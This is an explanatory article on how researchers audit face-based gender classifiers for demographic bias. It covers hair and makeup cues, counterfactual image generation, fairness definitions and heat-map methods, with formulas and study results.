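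One classifier used another IBM service to turn each cropped face into an embedding of 256 numbers. The team trained a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary between two categories, on the embeddings of 20,000 CelebA photographs. A second version used embeddings from ResNet-50, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of faces. The team reported results for two settings of this version.

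| Classifier without hair | Darker women | Lighter women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM embeddings | 66.3% | 80.6% | 91.5% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, first setting | 82.5% | 97.6% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50, second setting | 75.4% | 95.5% | 97.6% | 100% |

The gap between the two groups of women is 14 points in the first row, 15 in the second and 20 in the third. Hair is therefore not necessary for a gap of this size. Muthukumar and colleagues suggested that information about hair is unimportant, but that does not follow.

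A classifier trained without hair has to use other cues, so its results don't show what a different classifier uses when hair is visible. Two classifiers can show the same gap while relying on different cues, as the invented lipstick and hair models do. To find out whether Watson used hair, the team would have had to change the hair in the photographs and run Watson on them again.

### Contrastive explanations

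The team then looked for the parts of a face that were enough to produce an answer. They used the contrastive explanations method, which searches for a pared-down picture, mostly blank, that a network puts in the same category as the original. For an image X that the network f assigns to category k, the method chooses the picture Δ that minimises

c · f_κ(X, Δ) + β‖Δ‖₁ + ‖Δ‖₂²,

where

f_κ(X, Δ) = max{max_{k′≠k} f(Δ)_{k′} − f(Δ)_k, −κ}.

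Here f(Δ)_k is the network's raw score for category k when its only input is Δ. For a portrait labelled "female", the difference inside the braces is the male score minus the female score, so it is strongly negative when the network confidently classifies Δ alone as "female". Once the female score leads by κ, which the team set to 10, a bigger lead reduces the term no further.

The other two terms penalise everything left in the picture. ‖Δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel values and ‖Δ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. β, here 0.1, weights the first penalty, and c sets the weight given to preserving the category. The search tends to leave only pixels that help produce the answer.

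In portraits labelled "female", it left mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips pink or red. In those labelled "male", it left the nose and forehead. Muthukumar and colleagues suspected that the network had learned from the heavy makeup in celebrity photographs. They also cited measurements showing that women of European and African descent differ in the shape of their lips and cheekbones, and argued that a model trained mainly on European faces might therefore do worse on African ones.

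This is a plausible hypothesis, but the method did not test it. Features that are enough to produce an answer may not be the ones the network used in the full photograph, where hair or the jaw might also have been enough. The search favours whichever features produce the answer with the least material. If the pared-down picture includes red lips, it is still unclear whether the lipstick or the lip shape affected the answer. A mostly blank picture is also unlike anything in the training collection, so the network's answer to it may be a poor guide to its answers on ordinary faces.

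Testing whether missing lip colour causes the error gap would take another experiment, which the team did not run. If it does, adding lip colour to photographs of mislabelled darker-skinned women should correct many of the labels, and adding the same colour to an irrelevant part of the image should not.

### The problem of stand-in models

IBM's researchers had the same access to Watson as a customer and could not inspect its layers, so they trained a simple network of their own on 162,768 CelebA photographs and produced the explanations from that network instead. Auditors often have to use such a stand-in when they cannot inspect the product they want to understand.

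| Model | Darker women | Lighter women | Darker men | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Stand-in | 70.5% | 86.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Both models do worst on darker-skinned women, but the stand-in mislabels 13.2% of lighter-skinned women and Watson only 1.5%. Given their accuracy figures, the two must disagree on at least 25 darker-skinned and 35 lighter-skinned women. Watson must have used something in those faces that the stand-in did not use or weighted differently. A finding that the stand-in relies on lips is therefore a reason to test Watson's response to lips, but it cannot replace that test.

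Two models that perform the same task can fail on different people. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) ran two face detectors on the same photographs and compared results across groups defined by pronouns, skin type and ancestry. One detector did best on women with the lightest skin type and Asian ancestry, and the other on women with the next lightest type and African ancestry. They also did worst on different groups.

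Before relying on a stand-in model, an auditor can compare it with the product one face at a time, paying most attention to the faces that the product gets wrong. A better check is to edit photographs and see whether each edit moves both models' scores in the same direction by similar amounts. The auditor needs only the product's answers, preferably with scores. Models that respond alike to edits to hair may still respond differently to edits to lipstick.

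### Later evidence on hair, lighting and makeup

More recent studies of real photographs usually select pictures instead of editing them. Researchers look for photographs in which two groups share a suspected cue and check whether the gap between the groups shrinks. This avoids artificial-looking faces, but other properties can change along with the chosen cue. Many of these studies are about face recognition, so they are only indirect evidence about gender classifiers.

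Xiang and colleagues measured how errors in gender classification vary with hairstyle. Their collection contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people who consented to its use and stated their own pronouns. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, on captions about gender. Its error rate was lowest for stereotypical combinations, such as "he" with short hair, and it often misgendered long-haired people who use "he". Because the study compares different people, other differences that accompany hairstyle could explain part of the pattern. The same study traced the lower accuracy of three face recognition models on women to the greater variety of women's hairstyles.

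Early in 2025, Kurz, Wu and colleagues reported in *On the “Illusion” of Gender Bias in Face Recognition* that the gender gap in recognition vanishes when women's and men's photographs share certain attributes. They used labels for 40 attributes, such as hair colour, beards and glasses. Testing these one at a time is risky because some pairs have correlations of 0.75 or more in absolute value. Each attribute can be present, absent or ignored, which gives about 3⁴⁰, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹, combinations, so they used a program to search step by step for those that reduced the gap. An auditor who uses this approach should check the selected combinations on new photographs, because a search through many subsets can find some with a small gap by chance.

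Lighting can affect similarity scores even in police photographs taken under controlled conditions. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) examined the scores that a recognition model gave to pairs of mugshots of the same woman. White women's scores were lower on average than Black women's. When the researchers kept only pairs with almost equal skin brightness, the distance between the groups' score distributions fell by up to 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how brightness varied across the face reduced it by up to 57.6%.

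Overexposure, which erases detail, probably explains part of this. About 40% of white women's pictures with a single peak in skin brightness were at least as overexposed as an example in which a quarter of the skin pixels were nearly white. An auditor who saw only the original gap might have attributed it to race. However, the selected pairs differ from the rest in more than brightness. For example, two photographs with matching light may also have been taken on the same day.

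Balancing a cue in the training data does not guarantee that it will stop affecting a model's accuracy. In *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced* (2024), Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer trained face recognition models on equal numbers of clean-shaven and bearded faces, and accuracy still varied with facial hair. They also edited facial-hair pixels to vary the training data further, and found that the effect of facial hair could differ greatly between African-American and white men.

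To balance photographs by beard, someone first has to label the beards, and those labels can be biased too. *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022) combined products from Microsoft and Amazon to detect facial hair. The combination correctly labeled 81 of 100 clean-shaven white men but only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African-American men, and it also reported beards on some African-American women. Shadows or variations in skin pigment can cause such mistakes. An auditor who relied on these labels would be comparing bearded white men with a mixture of bearded and clean-shaven Black men. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of each group's labels by eye.

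Albiero, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy*, both edited and selected photographs. Women's photographs contain fewer pixels of face because their hair more often covers the ears and sides of the face, and their faces are smaller on average. The researchers masked the outer area of every picture, then paired each woman's photograph with the man's photograph whose visible face region overlapped hers most. In the original mugshots, the recognition models failed to match two pictures of the same person more often for women than for men. With the masked and paired photographs, women's rate of this error was equal to men's or slightly lower, and balancing the pictures for makeup lowered it further. The models were the same throughout, so the photographs must account for the change. Women still had the higher rate of the opposite error, in which a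 model matches pictures of two different people.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant effect of hair, but it considered only hair covering the forehead. A negative result like this doesn't show that other aspects of the cue have no effect.

There is less direct evidence on makeup and gender classification. *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) describes a test with a few internet photographs of people with and without eye makeup. A gender classifier trained on CelebA was always less confident that men were male when they wore eye makeup, sometimes enough to change its answer. Its confidence that women were female dropped by a smaller amount when they didn't wear it. The direction of these changes fits the suspicion about celebrity makeup, but people who put on makeup for a picture may also change their pose, hair or lighting. A stronger test would photograph many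 people before and after applying makeup, with the camera and lights fixed, and include a second bare-faced picture of each person to show how much the score varies between pictures without makeup.

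## Generating matched faces that differ in one feature

An image generator can produce several versions of an invented face that differ, ideally, in one feature, such as lipstick. An auditor then checks whether the classifier's answer changes between these versions, which researchers call counterfactual images. They make it possible to test features that people can't change for a second photograph, such as skin colour, and features that are hard to edit in photographs, especially hair length. However, an auditor can mistake a flaw in the generator for a flaw in the classifier.

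### Directions in the latent space

The early tests generated faces with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained together. The first, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The second learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, and G is trained to make that harder, so its faces become more realistic. The auditor needs only G. The set of all possible lists is called the latent space, and lists that are close together usually give similar faces.

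To find out which changes to z lengthen the hair, researchers generate thousands of random faces, ask people to rate the hair length in each, and fit a formula that predicts the rating from z:

hair(z) = n_h · z + b_h.

The weights n_h point in the direction in which predicted hair length grows fastest. Adding larger and larger multiples of n_h to z should give a series of faces with longer and longer hair.

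Moving a face along n_h can also change other features. If n_g is the corresponding direction for looking female, a step of size t along n_h changes the predicted gender rating by t(n_g · n_h), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. They rarely are, because women in the generator's training photographs tend to have longer hair. When Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) shortened the hair this way in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, the faces also became more masculine. A classifier that switched to "male" along such a series might have been responding to the jaw rather than the hair.

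Their remedy, orthogonalization, replaces n_h with a direction v that is perpendicular to the directions of all the other rated features. With only hair and gender, and with n_h and n_g of length 1, it is

v = n_h − (n_h · n_g) n_g.

Suppose n_h · n_g = 0.5. One step along n_h raises the hair rating by 1 and the gender rating by 0.5. One step along v raises the hair rating by 0.75 and leaves the gender rating unchanged, so a step a third longer raises the hair rating by the full 1. In the published examples, the masculine shift disappeared from the hair series. The skin colour series hardly changed, because its direction was already nearly perpendicular to the others.

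The correction covers only features that people have rated, and it works only to the extent that a linear formula describes the generator. It can also overcorrect. If raters judge gender partly by hair, keeping the gender rating constant while shortening the hair may require making the face more feminine.

### A thousand sets of eight faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues used this method to test gender classifiers. All four researchers worked at Amazon, and two also held university posts. Amazon sells a gender classifier, but they did not test it.

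They used StyleGAN2, a generator trained on photographs from Flickr. After fitting the directions to 5,000 random faces, they generated 1,000 sets of eight, with one face for each combination of pale or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each of the 13,000 pictures on eight scales: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the picture looked. The 520,000 ratings cost about $6,240, at 1.2 cents each.

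The ratings of the 8,000 test faces also supplied the labels, so the target is perceived gender. Raters saw some faces as male that the team had meant to be female, and the raters' answer counted as correct.

The team then removed pictures that looked fake and those with an ambiguous gender, skin colour or hair length, which left 5,713. Removing children and teenagers, to match the adults in *Gender Shades*, left 5,335. At least 334 of the 1,000 sets must have lost one or more faces, so the analysis compares groups of similar faces instead of complete sets of eight. It also provides little evidence about people of ambiguous appearance, on whom a gender classifier is probably most likely to err.

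The two classifiers were ResNet-50 networks, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace. Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided commercial products because a vendor can change them without notice. On a copy of the *Gender Shades* portraits, both networks did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial products had. On the generated faces, both made more errors on women than on men, and more on short-haired than long-haired women. Changing skin tone within otherwise similar groups had no consistent effect.

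### Estimating the effect of each feature

Even orthogonalized edits changed some unintended features, so the team used a regression to separate their effects. In its simplest form,

e_i = β₀ + Σ_j β_j x_ij + ε_i,

where e_i is the classifier's error on picture i, x_ij is 1 if the picture has feature j and 0 otherwise, and ε_i is whatever the features leave unexplained. The coefficient β_j is the average change in error when feature j is present and the others stay the same, provided that three assumptions hold:

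1. A linear formula fits the relationship reasonably well.
2. The formula includes every relevant feature.
3. It includes no feature that feature j itself influences.

Controlling for a consequence of a feature removes part of that feature's effect. For example, making a face look female also tends to add makeup, so a formula that controls for makeup leaves out any effect that gender has through makeup. This helps an auditor separate the cues, but it doesn't measure the total effect of looking female.

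Balakrishnan and colleagues used logistic regression because an error rate must lie between 0 and 1. In this method, the coefficients add to the logarithm of the odds of an error. Their chart shows the coefficients on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which would raise an error rate of 5% to 12.5%. A coefficient of 1.5 would raise it to 19%. Short and long hair have separate coefficients, so the effect of changing from one to the other is the difference between them.

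Facial hair had the largest coefficients, followed by gender, hair length and makeup. The coefficients for age and expression were mostly smaller, and those for skin tone were the smallest and close to zero.

These coefficients represent each feature's effect as the same for everyone, which Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. Hair length affected errors on women but barely affected errors on men. A feature that made the classifier more likely to answer "male" for everyone would increase errors on women and reduce them on men, and a single coefficient could average these effects to almost zero. The comparison within groups does not have this weakness, so it is better evidence that skin tone had little effect.

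Some of the gender effect may come from the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, most errors were on women, but Balakrishnan and colleagues found the fewest errors overall at 0.8. Age and gender also interacted, with the CelebA-trained network classifying many baby boys as female.

### Earrings and the result on skin tone

After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it turned a darker-skinned man into a woman. This violates the second assumption, because nobody had rated earrings and the regression could not adjust for them. If the classifiers treated earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have prevented errors on darker-skinned women in particular, which could have hidden an effect of skin tone.

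The generator also gave some men a beard along with longer hair. Raters had recorded facial hair, so the regression could control for it, but the simple comparison of groups could not. The added beards may be why long hair did not increase errors on men.

Skin tone, which the study tested, is also a narrower property than race. StyleGAN2 tended to produce white-looking faces, and darkening the skin of such a face does not give it the hair texture or facial structure of a typical woman from Senegal. A classifier's output could stay the same after that edit even if the classifier does badly on Senegalese women.

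Whether an effect appears can depend on the editing method. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested a classifier that predicts the CelebA label "Attractive". In the study's own counterfactual images, pale skin raised the score more than any other feature, but in the simpler edits used for comparison, skin colour had almost no effect. The simpler edits may have missed a real effect, or the more elaborate ones may have changed something besides the skin, so a finding of "no effect" applies only to the editing method used.

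### Do the Amazon and IBM results on hair conflict?

The IBM study, by Muthukumar and colleagues, concluded that hair length did not drive unequal accuracy, while Balakrishnan and colleagues, at Amazon, list it among the sources of bias. Both can be right because they tested different models in different ways. The IBM study found a gap with classifiers for cropped faces, so a gap can arise without hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested classifiers trained on pictures that included hair, and the errors changed when they changed the hair. Those classifiers therefore used hair, or something that the generator changed along with it.

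The generator also supplied cases that IBM's portraits lacked. Every man in IBM's collection had short hair, so nobody could use it to check whether long hair makes a classifier mistake men for women.

The studies disagree about the *Gender Shades* portraits. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the apparent effect of skin colour came from hair length, since short hair was more common among the darker-skinned women. Hair length can explain only part of the effect for IBM's Watson, which was also less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women when both groups had long hair. The explanation might still be right for the two ResNet-50 networks.

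The difference affects what a developer should do. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding training pictures of long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, whereas the original audit might suggest adding pictures of darker-skinned women. For a product like Watson, adding the pictures they recommend would probably leave much of the gap.

### Edits that change more than one feature

Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, examined this problem with a classifier that detects smiles. In ordinary CelebA photographs, it wrongly reported a smile on 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup and on 12.3% of those without. To find out whether makeup was responsible, they generated faces, moved them in the makeup direction d, and computed the average change in the score f:

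S(d) = average of [f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))].

A large value can mean that the classifier responds to makeup, or that it responds to something else the edit changed. The makeup direction often also changed hair style or colour, and sometimes hair length or whether the face had a beard.

An unintended smile would be even worse, because a smile detector is supposed to respond to it. If women smile more often than men in the training photographs, a direction for makeup or femininity can also add a smile. Denton and colleagues tried to prevent this by fitting each direction to equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces. They looked through the results and saw no change in expression. They also proposed a better check for later work, in which people would see the face before and after the edit and say whether another feature, such as the mouth, had changed. Raters could still miss a slight change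 that affects the classifier's score.

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit faces along CelebA's "Male" label. They objected to treating gender as two visibly distinct categories, and warned that the edit would change a collection of features that people associate with gender. That also makes an audit result hard to interpret, because if the classifier's answer changes after an edit for "femininity", the cause could be hair, makeup, the jaw or a combination.

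Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in the average, so the researchers counted switches from "smiling" to "not smiling" separately from switches in the other direction. The classifier was more sensitive to the edits when the original score was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the choice of starting faces affects the result.

### Artefacts and missing faces

Generated pictures can contain flaws that people do not notice but that affect a classifier, much as invisible traces of compression affected networks trained on ImageNet. The most harmful flaws grow as the edit gets larger. For example, darkening a face may move it further from the faces that the generator produces well.

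Balakrishnan and colleagues discarded pictures that raters considered likely to be fake, but this removes only visible flaws. Denton and colleagues took pairs of generated faces that their classifier had labelled "smiling" and generated new faces from points between them in the latent space. The classifier labelled 98% of these "smiling" too, so it was not erratic on generated pictures in general. A more direct control would move each face the same distance through the latent space as the real edit does, but in a direction that changes nothing raters can see. If the classifier's labels change about as often as they do after the real edit, artefacts could explain the result.

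Using a second generator is another check. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues, 2025) used StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion to test programs that decide whether a face is real or generated. The researchers set each generator to produce four faces for each of 46,656 combinations of features, or 186,624 pictures per generator. Five detectors showed largely unrelated patterns of bias on the same pictures. Lamsaf and colleagues concluded that the biases did not come from the generators, since a flaw in the pictures should have affected all the detectors alike.

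That argument rules out only flaws that affect every detector in the same way. The choice of generator mattered for UIA-ViT, one of the five detectors, which showed a significant bias for 17 of 25 features on StyleGAN's faces and for none on Stable Diffusion's. Lamsaf and colleagues also compared the results with those for real photographs from CelebA and generally found similar biases, though not in the same pattern for every detector.

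Their study also shows that matching can reveal a difference that an unmatched comparison misses. One detector showed no significant difference between all faces with heavy makeup and all those without it (p = 0.72), but the difference was highly significant when the faces compared shared all their other features (p < 0.001).

A skewed training collection also limits which faces a generator can produce. For example, Lamsaf and colleagues requested bearded children, which a generator may fail to draw if it has seen few of them. People can rate the pictures to find out which features appear. Balakrishnan and colleagues did this and showed that hair length was better balanced across gender and skin colour in their pictures than in three collections of real photographs. But people can rate only the faces that a generator produces, and Balakrishnan and colleagues had no tool for determining which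 kinds of face theirs could not make.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) later extended the approach to systems that identify whose face is in a picture.

### Editing real photographs by instruction

Newer tests often use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Some can edit a real photograph according to a written instruction, so the auditor does not have to fit directions in a latent space. But the instruction gives the auditor less control over what stays the same.

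Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, gave the diffusion editor InstructPix2Pix the instructions "turn the woman into a man" and "turn the man into a woman". Five people judged each pair by nine physical characteristics, such as the jawline and facial hair, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least three of them accepted it. Only 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA passed, and 144 of 632 from LFW, another collection of photographs of public figures.

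In CelebA, the judges rejected 57% of the edits to photographs of women and 80% of the edits to photographs of men, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs began with a photograph of a woman. The editor also tended to remove makeup when it turned women into men. Rejecting every such pair would have left too few pairs, so Jung and colleagues told the judges to accept changes in makeup. If a classifier's output differs between the two images in one of these pairs, a change in makeup, such as lipstick, could be the reason.

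Five other people checked the accepted pairs. They agreed that the person's apparent sex had changed in 96.5% of the CelebA pairs and 98.6% of the LFW pairs. They judged that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in an average of 96.0% and 93.8% of cases, respectively. They did not check hair length.

Software can measure where a picture has changed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), which used its pictures to test models that answer in words, compared 480 pairs of edited photographs and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. This is good evidence that the clothes and background stayed much the same, but it would not reveal an added smile or lipstick, because those changes are inside the face. The study also had GPT-4o name the race and gender in a sample of the pictures,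 and its answers matched the intended race in 97.9% of them and the intended gender in 100%. This confirms that the intended changes are visible but does not rule out other changes.

An auditor should also check whether edited pictures are simply harder to classify. An ordinary classifier that Jung and colleagues trained to detect blond hair was right on 95.5% of the CelebA test photographs but only 77.2% of the edited ones. The edit changed the answer in only 10.3% of the pairs, so at least 8 points of the 18-point drop must come from the choice of photographs, which included an unusually large share of rare cases such as blond men.

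### Stable answers and equal error rates

A classifier is counterfactually fair if its answer stays the same when an edit changes only a sensitive characteristic, such as a person's apparent sex. Group fairness, in the version Jung and colleagues used, requires that women and men with the same correct label be equally likely to receive each answer. Earlier studies of tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness implies group fairness, at least under certain conditions. Jung and colleagues tested whether this holds for images, using classifiers for blond hair in CelebA and for smiling in LFW.

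The table compares three ways of training the classifiers. Ordinary training does not account for fairness. Pairing adds a penalty when the scores for a photograph and its edited version differ. Distillation applies the same penalty and also trains a new classifier to reproduce, for both versions, the average of an ordinary classifier's internal numbers or scores.

| Collection and training | Accuracy | Answers changed by the edit | Largest gap between women and men |
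|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ordinary | 95.5% | 10.3% | 47.1 points |
| CelebA, pairing | 94.1% | 2.5% | 51.0 points |
| CelebA, distillation | 93.1% | 4.4% | 13.2 points |
| LFW, ordinary | 90.9% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
| LFW, pairing | 89.8% | 9.2% | 8.7 points |
| LFW, distillation | 89.3% | 7.9% | 1.9 points |

In CelebA, pairing removed three quarters of the changed answers but did not reduce the gap. It may have widened the gap, but each figure is an average over four trained copies, and the apparent increase was smaller than the gap's standard deviation under ordinary training (5.6 points).

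An invented example shows how a classifier can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it ignores everything that the edit changes, but errs on 5% of long-haired people and 25% of short-haired people. The edit leaves hair length alone, so no answer ever changes. If 80% of women and 10% of men have long hair, the error rates are

women: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 25 = 9%

men: 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 25 = 23%,

a gap of 14 points.

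Jung and colleagues prove a limit on how large such a gap can be. Let X_Y be the part of the picture that shows the target, such as hair colour, and let X_G be the part that shows a feature, such as hair length, that is correlated with the sensitive characteristic but not caused by it. For a counterfactually fair classifier, correct label y and answer y′,

gap ≤ Σ P(X_Y | y) × max |P(y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(y′ | X_Y, X_G′)|,

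where the sum runs over the possible values of X_Y and the maximum over all pairs of values X_G and X_G′. In words, the gap cannot exceed the average of the largest changes that hair length alone could make to the chance of an answer. In the example, the limit is 20 points if shorter hair only ever adds errors. A counterfactually fair classifier that ignored hair length as well would have no gap, as long as no other feature played the same role.

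The result depends on which features the edit leaves unchanged. In tabular data, a person's recorded sex is usually fixed, and features correlated with it are probably consequences of it. In a photograph, "sex" means visible characteristics such as a beard, which do not cause hair to be long or short.

To test this explanation, Jung and colleagues changed the hair length in 160 CelebA photographs. They painted rough strokes where hair should appear or disappear, and a diffusion model turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. The edits changed 15.3% of the classifier's answers with ordinary training, 20.4% with pairing and 10.9% with distillation. Training a classifier to ignore one set of cues therefore seems to have made it rely more on another. The evidence is limited, since the difference between ordinary training and pairing is about eight photographs per trained copy.

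Even when error rates for women and men are nearly equal, the edit can change the answers for many individuals in both groups. One method that trains for group fairness reduced the gap in error rates on LFW from 7.7 to 2.2 points, but the edit still changed 16.1% of the answers, compared with 18.1% under ordinary training.

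## Reading heat maps of the face

A heat map can help an auditor decide which part of the face to edit in a photograph. It colours each region according to how much that region influenced the classifier's output. Several methods produce heat maps, and a brightly coloured mouth means something different under each.

### Four ways to compute a heat map

The simplest method uses the gradient, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write as

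E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x,

where x is the picture and S is the score for a category. A pixel is bright if a tiny change in its value would change the score a lot. That is not the same as having contributed a lot to the score. Suppose a classifier's score depends only on the redness of the lips, r, and S = min(1, 2r), so that any redness above 0.5 gives the full score. For a woman with r = 0.8, a slightly paler lipstick would make no difference. The gradient is zero and the lips stay dark on the map, although the classifier uses nothing else.

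Integrated gradients avoids this problem by adding up the gradients on the way from a baseline picture x̄, often a black one, to the real picture:

E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

With a baseline of r = 0, the gradient in the example is 2 for the first 62.5% of the path and zero after that. The lips receive 0.8 × 2 × 0.625 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the pixels' values on the map add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. A pixel that is bright on the map therefore accounts for a large share of that difference. But a pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, black hair can hardly show up on the map, and darker skin has a smaller multiplier than lighter skin.

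*Grad-CAM* (2016) works with the output of a late layer of the network. This output consists of many coarse grids Aᵏ, each showing where in the picture a learned pattern occurs. The map is

g = ReLU(Σ_k a_k Aᵏ), with a_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂l/∂Aᵏ_ij,

where l is the category's raw score, Z is the number of positions in a grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A bright region contains patterns that tend to raise the score. The map is blurry because the grids are small. In a ResNet, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 7 by 7, so the lips may share a cell with part of the chin.

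The fourth method, occlusion, covers one patch of the picture at a time. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar, in *Explaining Deep Face Algorithms through Visualization*, give the formula

H_p = f(x) − f(x ⊙ (1 − p)),

where f is the classifier's confidence and p is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A bright region is one whose removal lowers the confidence. Occlusion needs only the classifier's scores, whereas the other three methods need access to the network. But a face with a black square on it is unlike the training pictures, so the classifier may react to the square itself.

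Occlusion can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If a classifier labels a face "female" when it detects either lipstick or long hair, covering the lips of a long-haired woman does not change the label. Integrated gradients does not completely solve this problem, since *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, does not address interactions between features.

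Different methods can produce different heat maps of the same face. John and colleagues tested an emotion classifier on a face with a smiling mouth and crying eyes. Occlusion marked plausible regions for each emotion, but Grad-CAM did not. In three models trained for different face tasks, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the centre of the face. These are only a few examples, and no one had independently established which regions the models used.

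### What a bright mouth leaves open

All four methods locate a cue without identifying it. If the mouth is bright on the map, the classifier could be responding to lipstick, lip shape, a smile, or the contrast between lips and skin. To separate these, an auditor can edit one property of the mouth at a time and compare the classifier's scores.

| Possible cue | Edit | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
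| Lipstick colour | Change the hue of the lips | Brightness, shape and expression |
| Contrast | Lighten or darken the lips | Hue, shape and expression |
| Lip shape | Make the lips fuller or thinner | Hue, brightness and expression |
| Smile | Turn a neutral mouth into a smile | Hue and brightness |

Adding a smile also stretches the lips, so it is evidence that the classifier relies on smiles only if it has a larger effect than changing the lip shape alone. Real lipstick usually changes both hue and contrast, so the auditor should also test those two edits together.

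John and colleagues describe a classifier that labelled a woman without makeup as male, and a heat map that highlighted the eyes. The map is equally consistent with a classifier that uses eye makeup and one that uses eye shape. The comparison of people with and without makeup in *Canonical Saliency Maps* is better evidence that the classifier uses makeup.

### FaceX

One map describes one photograph, and maps for the same classifier can differ. When Sarridis and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps for six random faces, using a gender classifier trained to depend on lipstick, the mouth was bright in some and not in others. FaceX therefore averages over a whole test collection. For picture i and region r, it computes

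IoR_{i,r} = Σ (G_i ⊙ M_{i,r}) / Σ M_{i,r},

where G_i is the heat map, scaled from 0 to 1, and M_{i,r} is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. This is the average brightness of the region. FaceX then averages it over all pictures that contain the region and ranks the 19 regions and accessories.

Sarridis and colleagues also trained classifiers on photographs selected so that a cue other than lipstick predicted gender. The table compares the results with the ranks for an ordinary gender classifier trained on CelebA.

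| Cue made to predict gender | Region | Rank in ordinary classifier | Rank after selecting photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | Lips | 1 | 1 |
| Necklace | Necklace | 3 | 2 |
| Earrings | Earrings | 6 | 5 |
| Blond hair | Hair | 18 | 3 |

The lipstick result is the least informative of these, because the lips already ranked first without the selection. Hair rose from 18th to 3rd, which is much better evidence that FaceX can detect a change in what a classifier has learned, although the two sets of ranks come from somewhat different test pictures.

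The experimenters knew which shortcut they had put into the training photographs, but they acknowledge that they did not know whether the classifier had learned it. When they made glasses predict gender, the glasses ranked only sixth, behind regions such as the eyes and nose. Either the classifier made little use of the glasses or the map put their influence in the wrong place. In the 12 experiments where two cues predicted the answer, both cues' regions ranked among the top three only 4 times. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that the classifiers learned the easier cue and neglected the other, but the maps may instead have missed a cue that the classifiers used.

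FaceX also displays the brightest small patches from each region to suggest what the classifier responds to. For classifiers trained with smiling as the shortcut, these patches clearly show smiles. But they also show teeth and stretched lips, so the edits in the earlier table are still necessary to tell which of these the classifier relies on.

### Attention-IoU and blond hair

Serianni and colleagues developed Attention-IoU to measure how much two maps overlap. The maps can be two heat maps, or a heat map and an outline of a region. After dividing each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1, they compute

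B(M₁, M₂) = Σ M̂₁M̂₂ / Σ ((M̂₁ + M̂₂)/2)²,

where the sums run over all positions. The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. Intermediate values can look high. If one map puts all its weight on one position and another splits it equally between that position and a second one, the score is 0.5/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.8.

They first tested the measure on pictures of cut-out birds placed on chosen backgrounds, so they knew which shortcut was available. As the share of training birds on a matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the heat map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%. Each figure is an average over 20 trained networks, so the trend is unlikely to depend on one unusual network.

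Next, they trained classifiers for CelebA's 40 labels and compared each label's map with the one for "Male". The overlap was highest for lipstick, at 0.94. The lipstick map was bright around the eyes, nose and hair as well as the mouth, which suggests that the network detected lipstick partly through other signs of gender.

The networks' answers for blond hair and wavy hair had similar correlations with "Male" (−0.35 and −0.38), but the overlap with the "Male" map was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair. Serianni and colleagues selected training photographs to make the correlations weaker or stronger. The overlap for wavy hair followed the correlation closely, with a Kendall's τ of about 0.78, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. For blond hair, τ was below 0.1. Serianni and colleagues inferred that an unlabelled confounder might accompany both blond hair and gender.

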